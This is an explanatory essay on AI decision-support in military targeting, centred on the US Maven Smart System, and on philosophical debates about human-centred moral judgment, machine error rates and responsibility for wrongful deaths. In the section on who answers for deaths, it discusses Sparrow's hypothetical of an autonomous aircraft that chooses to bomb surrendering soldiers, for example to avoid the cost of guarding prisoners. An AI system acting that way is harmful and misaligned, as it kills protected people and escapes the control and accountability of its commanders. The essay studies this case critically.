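# Human-centred moral decisions by AI, and keeping AI out of attack planning in war

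## How attacks are planned and where AI takes part

Military targeting is the work of choosing what to attack, deciding how, and checking the result. In a large armed force, intelligence analysts, weapons specialists, planners and lawyers prepare options for a commander. Over the past decade, artificial intelligence (AI) software has taken over parts of that preparation. It picks out vehicles in drone video, sorts intelligence reports and proposes which aircraft or missile battery should strike. These tasks feed into decisions about who may be killed, which are moral as well as military. Governments, humanitarian organisations and software suppliers disagree about how much of this work the software should do.

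The best documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US armed forces' main AI software for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number of users at over 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Not all of them choose targets, as the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has also cited logistics, force readiness and budgeting among the system's uses (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*).

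Public sources on Maven vary in reliability. The official ones are US targeting doctrine and the figures and demonstrations that Pentagon officials give in public. Much of the finer detail comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on those demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The rest is press reporting, often from unnamed officials.

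### The law that binds the attacker

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, contains three rules that matter at almost every stage of planning. *Distinction* is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. *Proportionality* forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The law gives no formula for comparing the two, so somebody has to judge whether the harm is excessive.

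*Precautions in attack* is a duty of diligence. Those who plan or approve an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be protected or the harm excessive. States agree more on the substance of these rules than on their wording. The United States, for example, has entered a reservation to the definition of distinction in *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine.

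The rules bind states and armed groups, and through them the people who plan, approve and carry out attacks, but not software. The International Committee of the Red Cross writes in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions on the use of force. The Pentagon takes the same position. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas quotes an official who places responsibility with "the human operator and the chain of command". Lyngaas also reports that the law makes commanders answerable but sets no explicit limit on where in the process AI may be used.

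Technology suppliers and their staff count as civilian in principle, but the ICRC warns that a company's infrastructure can become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would give the enemy a definite advantage.

### The targeting cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out US doctrine as a targeting cycle of six phases, some of which may run at the same time. In the first phase, the commander states what the operation should achieve, which kinds of target take priority, what forces may do to them and who may approve an attack. People do this work, though software can simulate how an adversary might respond. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) found few public details of AI use at this stage, and most of the uses it could document came later in the cycle.

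The next stage is **target development**. Analysts start from a system, such as an air defence network, and work down through its radars, missile sites and fuel stores to single targets, because a target's importance lies mostly in what it does for the rest of the system. Each candidate gets an electronic folder of intelligence, operational and legal information. If there is a high risk that analysts have misidentified a place, or if it may serve both civilian and military purposes, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. Vetting is optional because the agencies could not vet every target. In validation, a more general check, a board or similar body confirms that the candidate fits the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. Staff keep a separate no-strike list of protected places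 such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

Much of Maven's work happens at this stage. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) lists intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps among the system's inputs, and cites officials who say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting, which CSIS cites. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around anything in the pictures that resembles a military object.

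In the "targeting nomination workflow" that DefenseScoop describes, a person then confirms that the detected object is really there and nominates it, alone or with others. The software packages the data attached to the detection for the next stage. Doctrine uses "nomination" both for proposing a possible target and for putting a validated target forward for attack. DefenseScoop's description could fit either meaning, and the difference matters because only a validated target has been through the legal check.

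In the third phase, specialists called weaponeers **match weapons to targets**. They have used computer models for this since long before the current wave of AI. The models predict the level of damage from the target's size and hardness and the weapon's altitude and angle of fall. Trained and certified staff also estimate collateral damage, the harm to civilians and civilian property. Their estimate informs the commander's own judgment of proportionality. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that nobody is to settle a strike decision "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", and they send the most sensitive cases to the Secretary of Defense or the President. A military lawyer advises throughout.

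At this stage, Maven ranks the aircraft and other forces that could carry out the strike. The user compares them by operational criteria (time to strike, distance and fuel). CSIS writes that the same interface also holds information on civilian populations. Nadibaidze and colleagues write that armed forces can use such software to estimate civilian damage and even to assess whether a target is lawful. But Lyngaas writes that the technology is not ready to weigh how much civilian harm is acceptable, and experts say that people should never hand that judgment over.

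**Approval** comes fourth. Staff merge the nominations into one prioritised list, draw a line where they expect resources to run out, and brief the commander, who approves, rejects or amends the list. Orders then go out to the units. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools sift the data while humans always make the final decision to engage. This is an official assurance that a human decides, but it doesn't establish how much that person knows when deciding.

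The fifth phase is **the strike**. The unit plans its mission and confirms that the target is still valid and still at the location given in its folder. For targets that appear at short notice, forces use a faster sequence: find, fix the location, track, choose a means of attack, engage, assess. The same general standards apply, but a target may go forward with less supporting detail. Software saves the most time here. In an Army exercise, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images and the system passed the data to a Marine missile unit. The hand-over took 743 minutes at first and less than one minute after some years of work, an Army officer told Army Times in *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

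CSIS quotes an assessment that, in the same series of exercises, a cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as one that needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Both results measure speed and staffing, but neither gives the share of nominations that were wrong.

In **assessment**, the last step of the cycle, analysts judge whether the weapon worked, what it did to the target and anything nearby, and whether to strike again. Maven lets the user watch through the same sensors that found the target.

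Maven reduces much of this path to a few actions on a screen. Stanley demonstrated the software publicly in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes his commentary, in which an object becomes a detection with "left click, right click, left click", the detection moves into a workflow, the software helps to propose courses of action, and the user selects one and acts on it. Staff used to move the same information by hand between eight or nine systems.

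The quoted passages go from detection to course of action without mentioning the validation board or the no-strike list, but this does not show that commands skip them. A former senior defence official called the video an "extended Palantir commercial" and complained that it left viewers believing, wrongly, that AI was running the war. Still, a single interface now carries a case from first sighting to strike order, so the checks that doctrine requires no longer automatically get the time that slow hand-overs between offices used to provide.

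### What a language model adds

Project Maven's first detectors were image-recognition models. People label many pictures, and a program adjusts itself until its labels match theirs. It can then mark similar shapes in new footage. Such a model only identifies and locates objects. It cannot read an intercepted message or suggest why a column of trucks has stopped.

A large language model is trained on huge quantities of text to predict how a passage continues, and this general training enables it to summarise documents, answer questions and draft plans or computer code. CSIS finds that such a model appears to add two abilities to Maven. Analysts can question the system in ordinary language, and the model can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image-recognition software. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence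 Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that language models also help analysts to interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. An anonymous official at the same agency credited them with a fivefold gain in targeting speed on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS repeats these figures without giving a method for them, so they are best read as an insider's impression.

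The language model in Maven was at first Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. Accounts differ on how close it came to choosing targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), relying on Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, describes Claude as an interface added to older modules that helps coordinate them but does not directly recommend targets. Lyngaas's sources, whom he describes as familiar with US operations, said that tools like Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. These accounts are closer than they look, because a model that condenses thousands of detections into a page affects which ones a commander notices, whatever its formal role.

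The model used in Maven may since have changed. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had replaced Anthropic there after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use, but this is a single press report.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for a person to decide on. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The same image-recognition model could be used in either, but in a decision-support system its output appears on a screen for someone to act on, while in an autonomous weapon it triggers the attack.

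Military writers describe a person's role in relation to a "loop", the repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting. With a human *in* the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. A human *on* the loop supervises a system that will proceed unless the person intervenes. A human *out of* the loop has no chance to intervene once the system is running. Nadibaidze and colleagues classify decision-support systems as having a human in or on the loop, but add that neither position guarantees any particular quality of human involvement. Pentagon policy also leaves this unclear. A 2023 directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but, as Lyngaas notes, it leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation.

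In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue that these systems already take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can constrain or even exclude human involvement in decisions with legal weight. Public debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons instead, partly because decision support sounds harmless. Dorsey and Bo rely on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023 rather than direct observation, but the mechanism is easy to see in Maven, where a person may approve every strike and still be choosing from targets that software identified and weapons that it ranked.

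This leaves two questions. Should AI systems make or support moral judgments about harm, and if so, in what sense should those judgments be human-centred? Can anyone keep AI from helping to plan attacks in war, when armed forces have strong reasons to resist such a limit?

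## What a human-centred moral decision could mean

Companies and governments often promise "human-centred" AI, and the International Committee of the Red Cross uses the phrase for its position on AI in war. Definitions vary. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) quotes several, including IBM's, which covers systems that amplify human abilities instead of displacing them, preserve human control and meet human needs. The European Union's definition puts human values at the centre and gives human beings a unique moral status. These differences do little harm when the AI is an office assistant, but in targeting, a commander, a software supplier and a philosopher can all call for human-centred decisions and want different things.

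The phrase covers three separate claims. The first, about *human interests*, is that harm to people is what counts morally, or counts most. The second, about *human authority*, is that people must make the decision. The third, about *human opinion*, is that the moral standard comes from what people think, so the right choice is the one most of them would favour.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. A machine might send out rescue helicopters to save as many human lives as possible, without counting animals or taking orders from anyone. It would serve human interests without human authority, and its builder might believe that saving the most lives is right whatever the public thinks. A judge with the final say over a plan to drain a marsh has human authority, but she may give weight to the birds and overrule the local majority. A program that polls the public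 and automatically carries out the winning option follows human opinion, but no person decides the particular case, and the program would save a dog over a burglar if the public preferred that.

Some philosophers hold such mixed positions. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, defends human authority, rejects human preference as the measure of right and wrong, and leaves open that people may have duties to animals or even to inanimate nature. His case for human authority does not depend on people deciding better than machines. In cancer diagnosis, he writes, accuracy may be all that matters, whether the answer comes from a doctor or a program. But a prison sentence from a machine would lose something even if it were less biased than a judge's, because a defendant has a claim to reasons he can understand, from somebody who can answer for the decision. Arguments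 that only humans may decide to kill extend this reasoning to war.

People seem to insist on human authority mainly where human lives are at stake. *Bio-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Stellinga, Korenhof and Blok, 2025) describes an underwater drone that uses machine vision to find crown-of-thorns starfish on the Great Barrier Reef and kills them by injection. It does this without a person choosing each target, so it would be an autonomous weapon if its targets were human.

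### Whose interests count

The claim about human interests has an older name in moral philosophy, *anthropocentrism*, which is the view that humans have more moral value in themselves than other beings, or that they alone have it. *Anthropocentrism and Environmental Wellbeing in AI Ethics Standards* (Rigley, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) calls the first version moderate and the second strong. On the moderate version, a cow matters for her own sake, but human welfare takes priority when it conflicts with hers. On the strong version, a cow or a river matters only for what it does for people. The strong version can still protect animals and nature. Kant thought that animals exist only as means, yet he condemned cruelty to them because it corrupts the person who commits it, and needless destruction of nature because other people may have a use for it.

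Rigley and colleagues examined whether calls for human-centred AI are anthropocentric in this sense. They drew 146 AI ethics standards, published between 2011 and 2021, from an earlier survey and a public inventory. Governments had issued 30% of them and private companies 27%. Most of the rest came from research groups, professional associations and non-profits. The team checked each standard for explicitly human-centred wording, for any concern with humans or nonhumans, and for the content of its core principles. The study was a scoping review, which maps a field without grading the quality of the material it collects.

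All 146 standards showed concern for humans, and 26% also showed some concern for something else. Human-centred wording appeared in 27%, and none of those had a core principle about animals or nature alone. Among standards with core principles, 69% had one on the benefit of or respect for humans, and 20% included nonhumans. Elsewhere the paper gives the 69% as a share of all standards, so the gap between the two figures is more reliable than either one. Private companies, non-profits and research groups used human-centred wording most and mentioned nonhumans least, while governments and professional associations did the reverse.

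From this, Rigley and colleagues conclude that most human-centred standards comply with strong anthropocentrism. The counts don't quite support that, because a company that promises to respect human rights and never mentions wetlands may only have been thinking of data protection. The 26% figure is also generous, since the review's examples of concern for nonhumans include a guide to automated driving that treats landscape as a condition the car has to cope with. Still, the review documents a widespread omission, which matters because engineers who turn principles into software are unlikely to build a measure for a harm that their guidelines never mention.

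The main case against anthropocentrism starts from sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Belshaw, in *What's Wrong with Anthropocentrism?*, arrives at sentience by elimination. A river can become more or less useful, but nothing is good or bad for the river itself. Drought is bad for a tree, but that alone gives nobody a reason to water it, as there would be if the tree felt pain. The capacity to feel is therefore what counts, and many animals have it. If pain matters because of how it feels, the sufferer's species seems irrelevant, and critics put a preference for one's own species on a par with racism or sexism.

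This view conflicts with a common intuition. Almost everyone would save a baby from a burning house before a kitten, and many would save one person before a hundred antelopes. Belshaw reconciles the two by separating pain from death. He holds that an animal's pain matters exactly as much as equal human pain, so a rescuer who can relieve either a child or a lamb in the same distress might as well toss a coin. But he thinks a painless death is bad for a person and no loss to an animal, because animals do not plan for a future or want their lives to continue. On this account, people can be harmed in more ways than animals, but the same harm doesn't matter more because it happens to a person.

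Belshaw admits that both claims are controversial. His claim about death does not explain the case he begins with, because a newborn baby makes no plans either. It also seems odd to say that an animal with years of comfortable grazing ahead loses nothing by dying merely because it cannot think about those years.

A defender of human priority can grant that animals matter and still justify that priority by *special obligations*. Parents save their own child before a stranger's without believing that their child is worth more. Perhaps humans owe each other something similar as members of one community, which would explain the burning house without ranking species. But racists have also claimed to be looking after their own, so the defender must say why shared humanity creates an obligation when shared race does not. Targeting raises a more serious problem, because special obligations mostly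 entitle people to help their own first and rarely permit them to harm outsiders. A father may feed his daughter before other children, but he may not burn down a neighbour's house to keep her warm. In war, loyalty to one's own usually means favouring one's own soldiers over the other side's civilians, and the principles of distinction and proportionality restrain that partiality.

Another reply is that ethics is unavoidably human-centred, because every moral judgment anyone has made came from a human mind, shaped by human senses and human lives. On this view, even concern for animals is a human concern.

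Rodilosso, a philosopher at the University of Rome Tor Vergata, accepts that people can only reason from a human standpoint but denies that anthropocentrism follows. Rodilosso proposes being human-centred in knowledge but not in value, since what people reason about, and what they find valuable, need not be human. Astronomers, for example, make every observation through human instruments and theories, but the stars are no less real. Rodilosso wants to keep human-centredness in this limited sense because giving it up altogether would mean giving up human control over technology. The distinction removes a bad argument for ignoring animals, but it doesn't establish how much they count, and people can still only estimate a cow's suffering from a human standpoint.

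In *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions* (2026), the philosopher Battaglia bases a similar position on responsibility. She draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Being able to control one's conduct in this way is a burden and gives nobody a higher rank in nature. Belshaw likewise calls humans the custodians of nature "whether we like it or not", since as far as anyone knows they alone can be blamed for what happens to it. Human authority can therefore rest on people's ability to answer for their choices, without assuming that only people matter.

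Stellinga and colleagues go further and propose "bio-centered AI", which would base moral decisions about AI on the biosphere, meaning all the ecosystems that support life. A targeting officer would find this hard to use because an ecosystem has no single welfare to measure, and what is good for one species in it may be bad for another.

### Which humans

The label "human-centred" excludes very little until somebody says which people it means, which is a problem even for those who put people first. Advocates of human-centred AI usually contrast it with technology-centred AI, but hardly anyone defends building AI for the machines' sake. People build AI to serve people, including those who want to hit a missile launcher. A company can easily adopt the label because it sets no test that the company could fail.

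The French philosopher Michel Foucault argued in *The Order of Things* that the idea of "the human" is a fairly recent product of the modern sciences and could have turned out differently. If he is right, "the human" is not a fixed standard for checking a technology, and nobody can simply read off a list of properly human values. There is also a practical reason for caution, because whoever defines the human also decides who is excluded. Propagandists in the Rwandan genocide, for example, called Tutsis cockroaches. Rodilosso lists women, Black people, queer people, disabled people and the poor among those whom a narrow definition can exclude. Battaglia observes that people have appealed to "the human" both to justify actions and to condemn the same actions as unjust.

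The same doubt applies to using human control to address bias in software. Much of the bias comes from data that people produced and choices that engineers made. Adding another person may correct that bias or introduce more.

### Whether opinion can set the standard

If philosophers cannot agree on human values, one alternative is to ask people. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, did this with an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The player sees two outcomes, one if the car stays on course and one if it swerves, and clicks on the preferable one. A session has 13 such accidents. The scenarios vary nine factors:

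- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- men or women
- fit or less fit
- higher or lower social status
- passengers or pedestrians
- people crossing legally or jaywalking
- staying on course or swerving

Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

The researchers calculated how much more often players spared characters with a given attribute than characters with the opposite one, averaged over everything else in the scenes. The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and young over old. For age, the difference in probability was 0.49, so in a straight choice between a younger and an older group, players spared the younger about three times in four. Nearly half a million players also filled in a questionnaire, and none of the six traits it covered, such as gender, income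 or religiosity, split people into groups with opposite preferences.

Countries differed more. The researchers found three clusters among the 130 countries with at least 100 players and labelled them Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster, mostly Latin America plus France and some territories with French ties, had a much weaker preference for saving humans over pets. Players from individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger number, and those from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers.

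A designer who wanted to program the majority's view would therefore first have to choose which group's majority to follow. This choice is especially awkward in war, because the attacker's public and the people living near the target may disagree, and only the people near the target are in danger.

The preferences themselves are a worse problem. Players tended to spare athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people. When the researchers ranked single characters by how readily players spared them, the dog ranked above the criminal. So an AI that faithfully applied human opinion would not always put human interests first. It would also conflict with considered public rules, such as those of a 2017 German government commission on automated driving, which ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age. Age was one of the distinctions that players drew most strongly.

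Awad and colleagues do not claim that the majority is right, and they write that public preferences should not necessarily be the "primary arbiter" of policy. Their sample was self-selected, though they find it somewhat reassuring that countries culturally close to the United States also played the game more like Americans. Their reason for consulting the public is practical: people will refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant. That argument does not apply to missiles, because the people most affected by a strike cannot refuse them.

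Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them, object to the whole approach. Battaglia, who shares this view, says that people who call an act wrong are trying to be right about something that does not depend on their own opinions. If majority opinion made acts right, someone who opposed slavery when most people accepted it would have been mistaken until enough others changed their minds. Tasioulas asks why, if satisfying preferences is all that matters, Rome should not have fed a few Christians to the lions to please a large enough crowd. Preferences may also come from prejudice, false information or adapting to oppression. He thinks ethics is largely about what people's preferences ought to be.

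Moral realists, who hold that moral truths are independent of opinion, must explain how anyone discovers those truths and why thoughtful people in different cultures disagree. But one can doubt realism and still reject the majority's answers as a standard. Most philosophers who tie morality to human attitudes mean attitudes that people would keep after learning more and reflecting, and a game about runaway cars doesn't test for that. Survey results can help a decision-maker notice a consideration she has missed or anticipate public anger. Tasioulas also values public participation because it treats citizens as free and equal. That is a reason to give them a say, so it bears on the claim about authority, but it doesn't show that they will decide well.

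### Two strikes on one launcher

An invented case shows how far the three senses diverge. A commander can strike a mobile missile launcher beside a farm or wait until it moves into a dry reed marsh. Planners estimate that a strike at the farm would give each of three farm workers a one in ten chance of being killed, which puts the chance of at least one death at a little over one in four. Nobody is near the marsh, but a strike there would start a fire that destroys the wetland and kills 400 cattle. Either strike would destroy the launcher, and the delay itself would do no harm.

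| Sense of "human-centred" | Strike at the farm | Strike in the marsh | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human interests, strong version | Three lives at risk | Counts only as people's lost food, water and income | Marsh, unless people depend on it to survive |
| Human interests, moderate version | Three lives at risk | Cattle and wetland also count somewhat for their own sake | Marsh, with more regret |
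| Human authority | Acceptable if a person truly decides | Acceptable if a person truly decides | No ranking |
| Human opinion | Unknown until someone asks | Unknown until someone asks | Probably marsh |

Even under the strong version, where only people matter, an estimate of harm has to include more than deaths within the blast radius. If a village lives off the herd and drinks from the marsh, burning both may kill more people than the strike at the farm, though those deaths would come later and outside the drone's view.

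Someone who bases moral concern on sentience could reach the opposite result. If animal pain counts as much as human pain, 400 cattle burning to death is a very large harm compared with a risk to three people. On Belshaw's account, the harm to the cattle depends almost entirely on how they die, so killing the same herd instantly in the blast would add nearly no harm for the animals' own sake. The loss of the reeds would not count in itself either, though it would for a biocentrist, who gives every living thing value of its own.

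Human authority concerns how the choice is made, so it does not rank the options. A person could pick either strike, for good or bad reasons. Tasioulas would add that lives and wetlands may have no common scale, so there may be no single best answer. He thinks such cases give good reason to leave the choice to people. The entry for human opinion is a guess from the Moral Machine's results, which are a poor guide here because they involve pets on a road rather than a herd and a marsh.

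The senses of "human-centred" also affect each other when software prepares the choice. Suppose a system like Maven recorded people near the target but not livestock or wetlands. The screen would then show the marsh as the option that does no harm. A human would still approve the strike, which would seem to meet the requirement of human authority, but whoever chose the data fields would already have decided whose interests count.

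### What the law of war protects beyond human life

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that sets detailed rules on attacks, includes damage to civilian objects in its proportionality test, along with death and injury. The cattle are civilian objects, and on the usual reading so is the marsh, unless armed forces are using them for military purposes. Their loss therefore counts against the strike, but the treaty does not specify how to weigh a herd against a human life.

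Article 54 of the protocol gives further protection to things civilians need to survive, including crops, livestock and drinking water installations. It forbids attacking them for the purpose of denying people sustenance. The fire in the marsh would not normally break this rule, because the cattle die as a side effect, but burning the marsh to starve the village would.

Two other articles protect the natural environment directly. Article 35 bans methods of warfare that are likely to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to it, without mentioning people. Article 55 repeats the ban but links it to the health or survival of the population. The two articles reflect both sides of the argument about anthropocentrism. The threshold is very high because the damage must meet all three conditions, and some of the delegates who drafted the text measured "long-term" in decades, so damage to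 a single marsh would rarely qualify. The United States has not ratified the protocol and does not accept either rule as binding custom.

The protocol treats livestock as property and as food, and none of these articles protects the cattle on the grounds that they can suffer. A lawyer who reviews the marsh strike therefore has to ask who owns the herd and who gets food from it, but does not have to ask whether the animals will burn.

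## Whether a machine should judge who may be killed

The demand that a person decide who may die in war is easy to defend while machines make more mistakes than people, but harder if they make fewer. In an invented example, an armed force's 1,000 strikes kill 50 civilians by mistake when people choose the targets and 30 when a machine does. Anyone arguing for or against machine judgment then has to decide how much the 20 people spared should count, and who, if anyone, must answer for the 30 deaths.

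Philosophers have mostly had autonomous weapons in mind, but some of their arguments also apply to software that only recommends.

### Fewer wrongful deaths

The obvious argument for using the machine is that it saves 20 people. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the argument's best-known defender. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) summarises the argument in two premises. The moral premise is that an army may use robots so long as fewer people die than if humans did the fighting. The factual premise is that robots will meet that condition. If both are true, armies may use robots once they meet it.

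Arkin asks only that a robot behave better than the average soldier, not that it be morally perfect. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, he bases his view of the average soldier mainly on a US Army medical survey of troops in Iraq. Troops admitted to war crimes, described others they had seen but not reported, and did not always know what counts as one, in numbers the essay calls staggering. Schieman lists Arkin's reasons for expecting a robot to do better. It would feel no fear, anger or frustration, and would not share the biases that distort human judgment. Engineers could give it better sensors and program it to be more cautious about harming bystanders.

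The survey does not fully support the argument, because it covers misconduct by soldiers, whereas the 50 deaths in the example are mistakes. An analyst at a headquarters who mistakes a wedding convoy for an armed column is probably neither frightened nor vengeful. Emotion also prevents some killings, as when a soldier pities the man in his sights and holds his fire. Removing emotion could therefore raise or lower the number of wrongful deaths, and only measurement can show which.

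Arkin also designed a safeguard, the *ethical governor*, which takes its name from the device that limits the speed of a steam engine. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon, and it works by veto:

1. The governor turns sensor data and mission information into statements about the situation, such as "the target is a tank" or "the target is in a cemetery".
2. It compares these statements with prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single breach blocks the attack.
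3. It checks whether the robot's orders actually require lethal force against this target. If they do not, it blocks the attack.
4. It compares the available weapons and firing positions to find a combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. A more important target can justify more harm. If no combination is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

The design depends on accurate inputs. If the image-recognition model labels an ambulance as an army truck, no prohibition applies and the attack goes ahead. For the last step, somebody also has to supply a figure for how much civilian harm each target is worth.

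The figure of 20 lives saved also depends on the number of strikes staying the same. Armed forces want targeting software largely because it is fast, and that speed may lead them to strike more often. At the machine's error rate of 3%, about 1,670 strikes would kill 50 civilians by mistake, as many as died when people chose the targets, and 2,000 strikes would kill 60.

### Who answers for the thirty

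The best-known objection has nothing to do with error rates. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine attacked for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it here. His argument runs as follows:

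1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. When a weapon truly chooses its own targets, neither its programmers, nor the commander, nor the machine can fairly answer for them.
3. So an army may not use a weapon that truly chooses its own targets.

Sparrow defends the first premise partly by appeal to respect. He argues that killing an enemy without anyone accepting responsibility treats him like vermin, and that his relatives are entitled to know who killed him and why. Sparrow's practical reason is that courts have nobody to prosecute if nobody is responsible for war crimes.

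To support the second premise, he considers who might be held responsible. Programmers may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, and if the system learns from experience, they can't control what it later does, any more than parents can control their grown children. A commander answers for a stray artillery shell, but only because the shell makes no choices. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that people would take seriously. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to die would be no better than sending a soldier. The result is what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which no person can fairly answer because a machine made the choice.

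This argument does not depend on the 20 survivors, since neither premise concerns the number of deaths. Many of the 50 deaths would be honest mistakes for which nobody deserves punishment, and Sparrow accepts that such accidents happen in every war. They differ from the other 30 because a person made each of the 50 choices and can explain it.

The argument also applies to fewer weapons than its title suggests. Sparrow compares the autonomous weapons of his day to artillery, whose users remain responsible when a shell goes astray. A model that draws boxes around vehicles does not choose its own ends in his sense. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) takes the same view of near-future robots. It argues that they get their goals from people, so they can malfunction but cannot commit war crimes, and that responsibility belongs to the whole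 system of people and machines. On this view, a person can still be held responsible for the 30.

Several philosophers think the responsibility gap can be closed even for more independent machines. MacIntosh (2017) compares deploying a robot to sending a soldier into battle or a police officer on patrol. In each case someone delegates a task to an agent they do not directly control, and law and morality have long had rules for that. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest a "blank check", by which a person of high rank accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. This meets part of Sparrow's worry about fairness, because a general who volunteers has less ground for complaint than an officer who is blamed by default. It does less for the relatives of the person killed, because they would know who was responsible but the general could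 not tell them why the machine selected that person.

### A tolerable rate of error

Simpson and Müller reject the gap and propose a different way to divide responsibility. They begin with Sparrow's own comparison to child soldiers, who he argues are independent enough that their commanders do not control them, yet too immature to answer for what they do. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, is clearly responsible for killings by the children it abducted, as are the adults who armed them. Handing a dangerous tool to someone who is almost competent to use it is negligent, like letting a learner driver take the car out alone.

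Simpson and Müller's own model is a bridge. An engineer must build it to a required standard, an inspector must check it, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If it collapses under a lorry that is too heavy, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because there was too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. If a flood expected once in 300 years sweeps it away, nobody is to blame for the deaths, because a bridge strong enough to survive might have cost money that would have done more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the *tolerance level*.

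Under this model, governments must set the standard for weapons and license only machines that meet it, engineers must build to it, and commanders must use the machines only in the conditions for which they were tested. If a machine kills a civilian because one of them failed in their duty, whoever failed is to blame. If everyone did their duty and the machine still kills, say, one civilian for every hundred fighters, nobody is to blame for those civilian deaths. Somebody may still owe the family compensation, just as a drug company may owe it to a patient who suffers a known side effect from a properly tested medicine. Each of the 30 deaths would therefore need its own investigation, and some investigations might find no one to blame.

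This makes the tolerance level the moral question. To address why civilians in the country under attack should accept any risk from a machine that protects only the attacker's soldiers, Simpson and Müller adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
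| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than policy E, but it does so by making a million people five times less safe than before, and they could reasonably object. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer than if nothing were done. Simpson and Müller think robots can be like policy G, because the attacker's soldiers face no danger and the civilians on the other side face less than they would from human troops.

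They derive two conditions from this. A civilian's risk of unjust death from a force with robots (*r2*) must be lower than the risk from an all-human force (*r1*), and it must be as low as technology allows. The machine with 30 errors meets the first condition if the number of strikes does not rise. It fails the second if a machine with 20 errors is feasible, even though it beats human judgment.

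The first condition has to hold for each group of civilians as well as in total, because the objection to policy F was that some people lost so that others could gain. Suppose 40 of the 50 human mistakes happen in a city and 10 in the villages around it, while the machine makes 10 in the city and 20 in the villages. With the same number of strikes in each place, the total still falls from 50 to 30, but a villager's risk doubles, so the villagers can make the same complaint as the million people in policy F.

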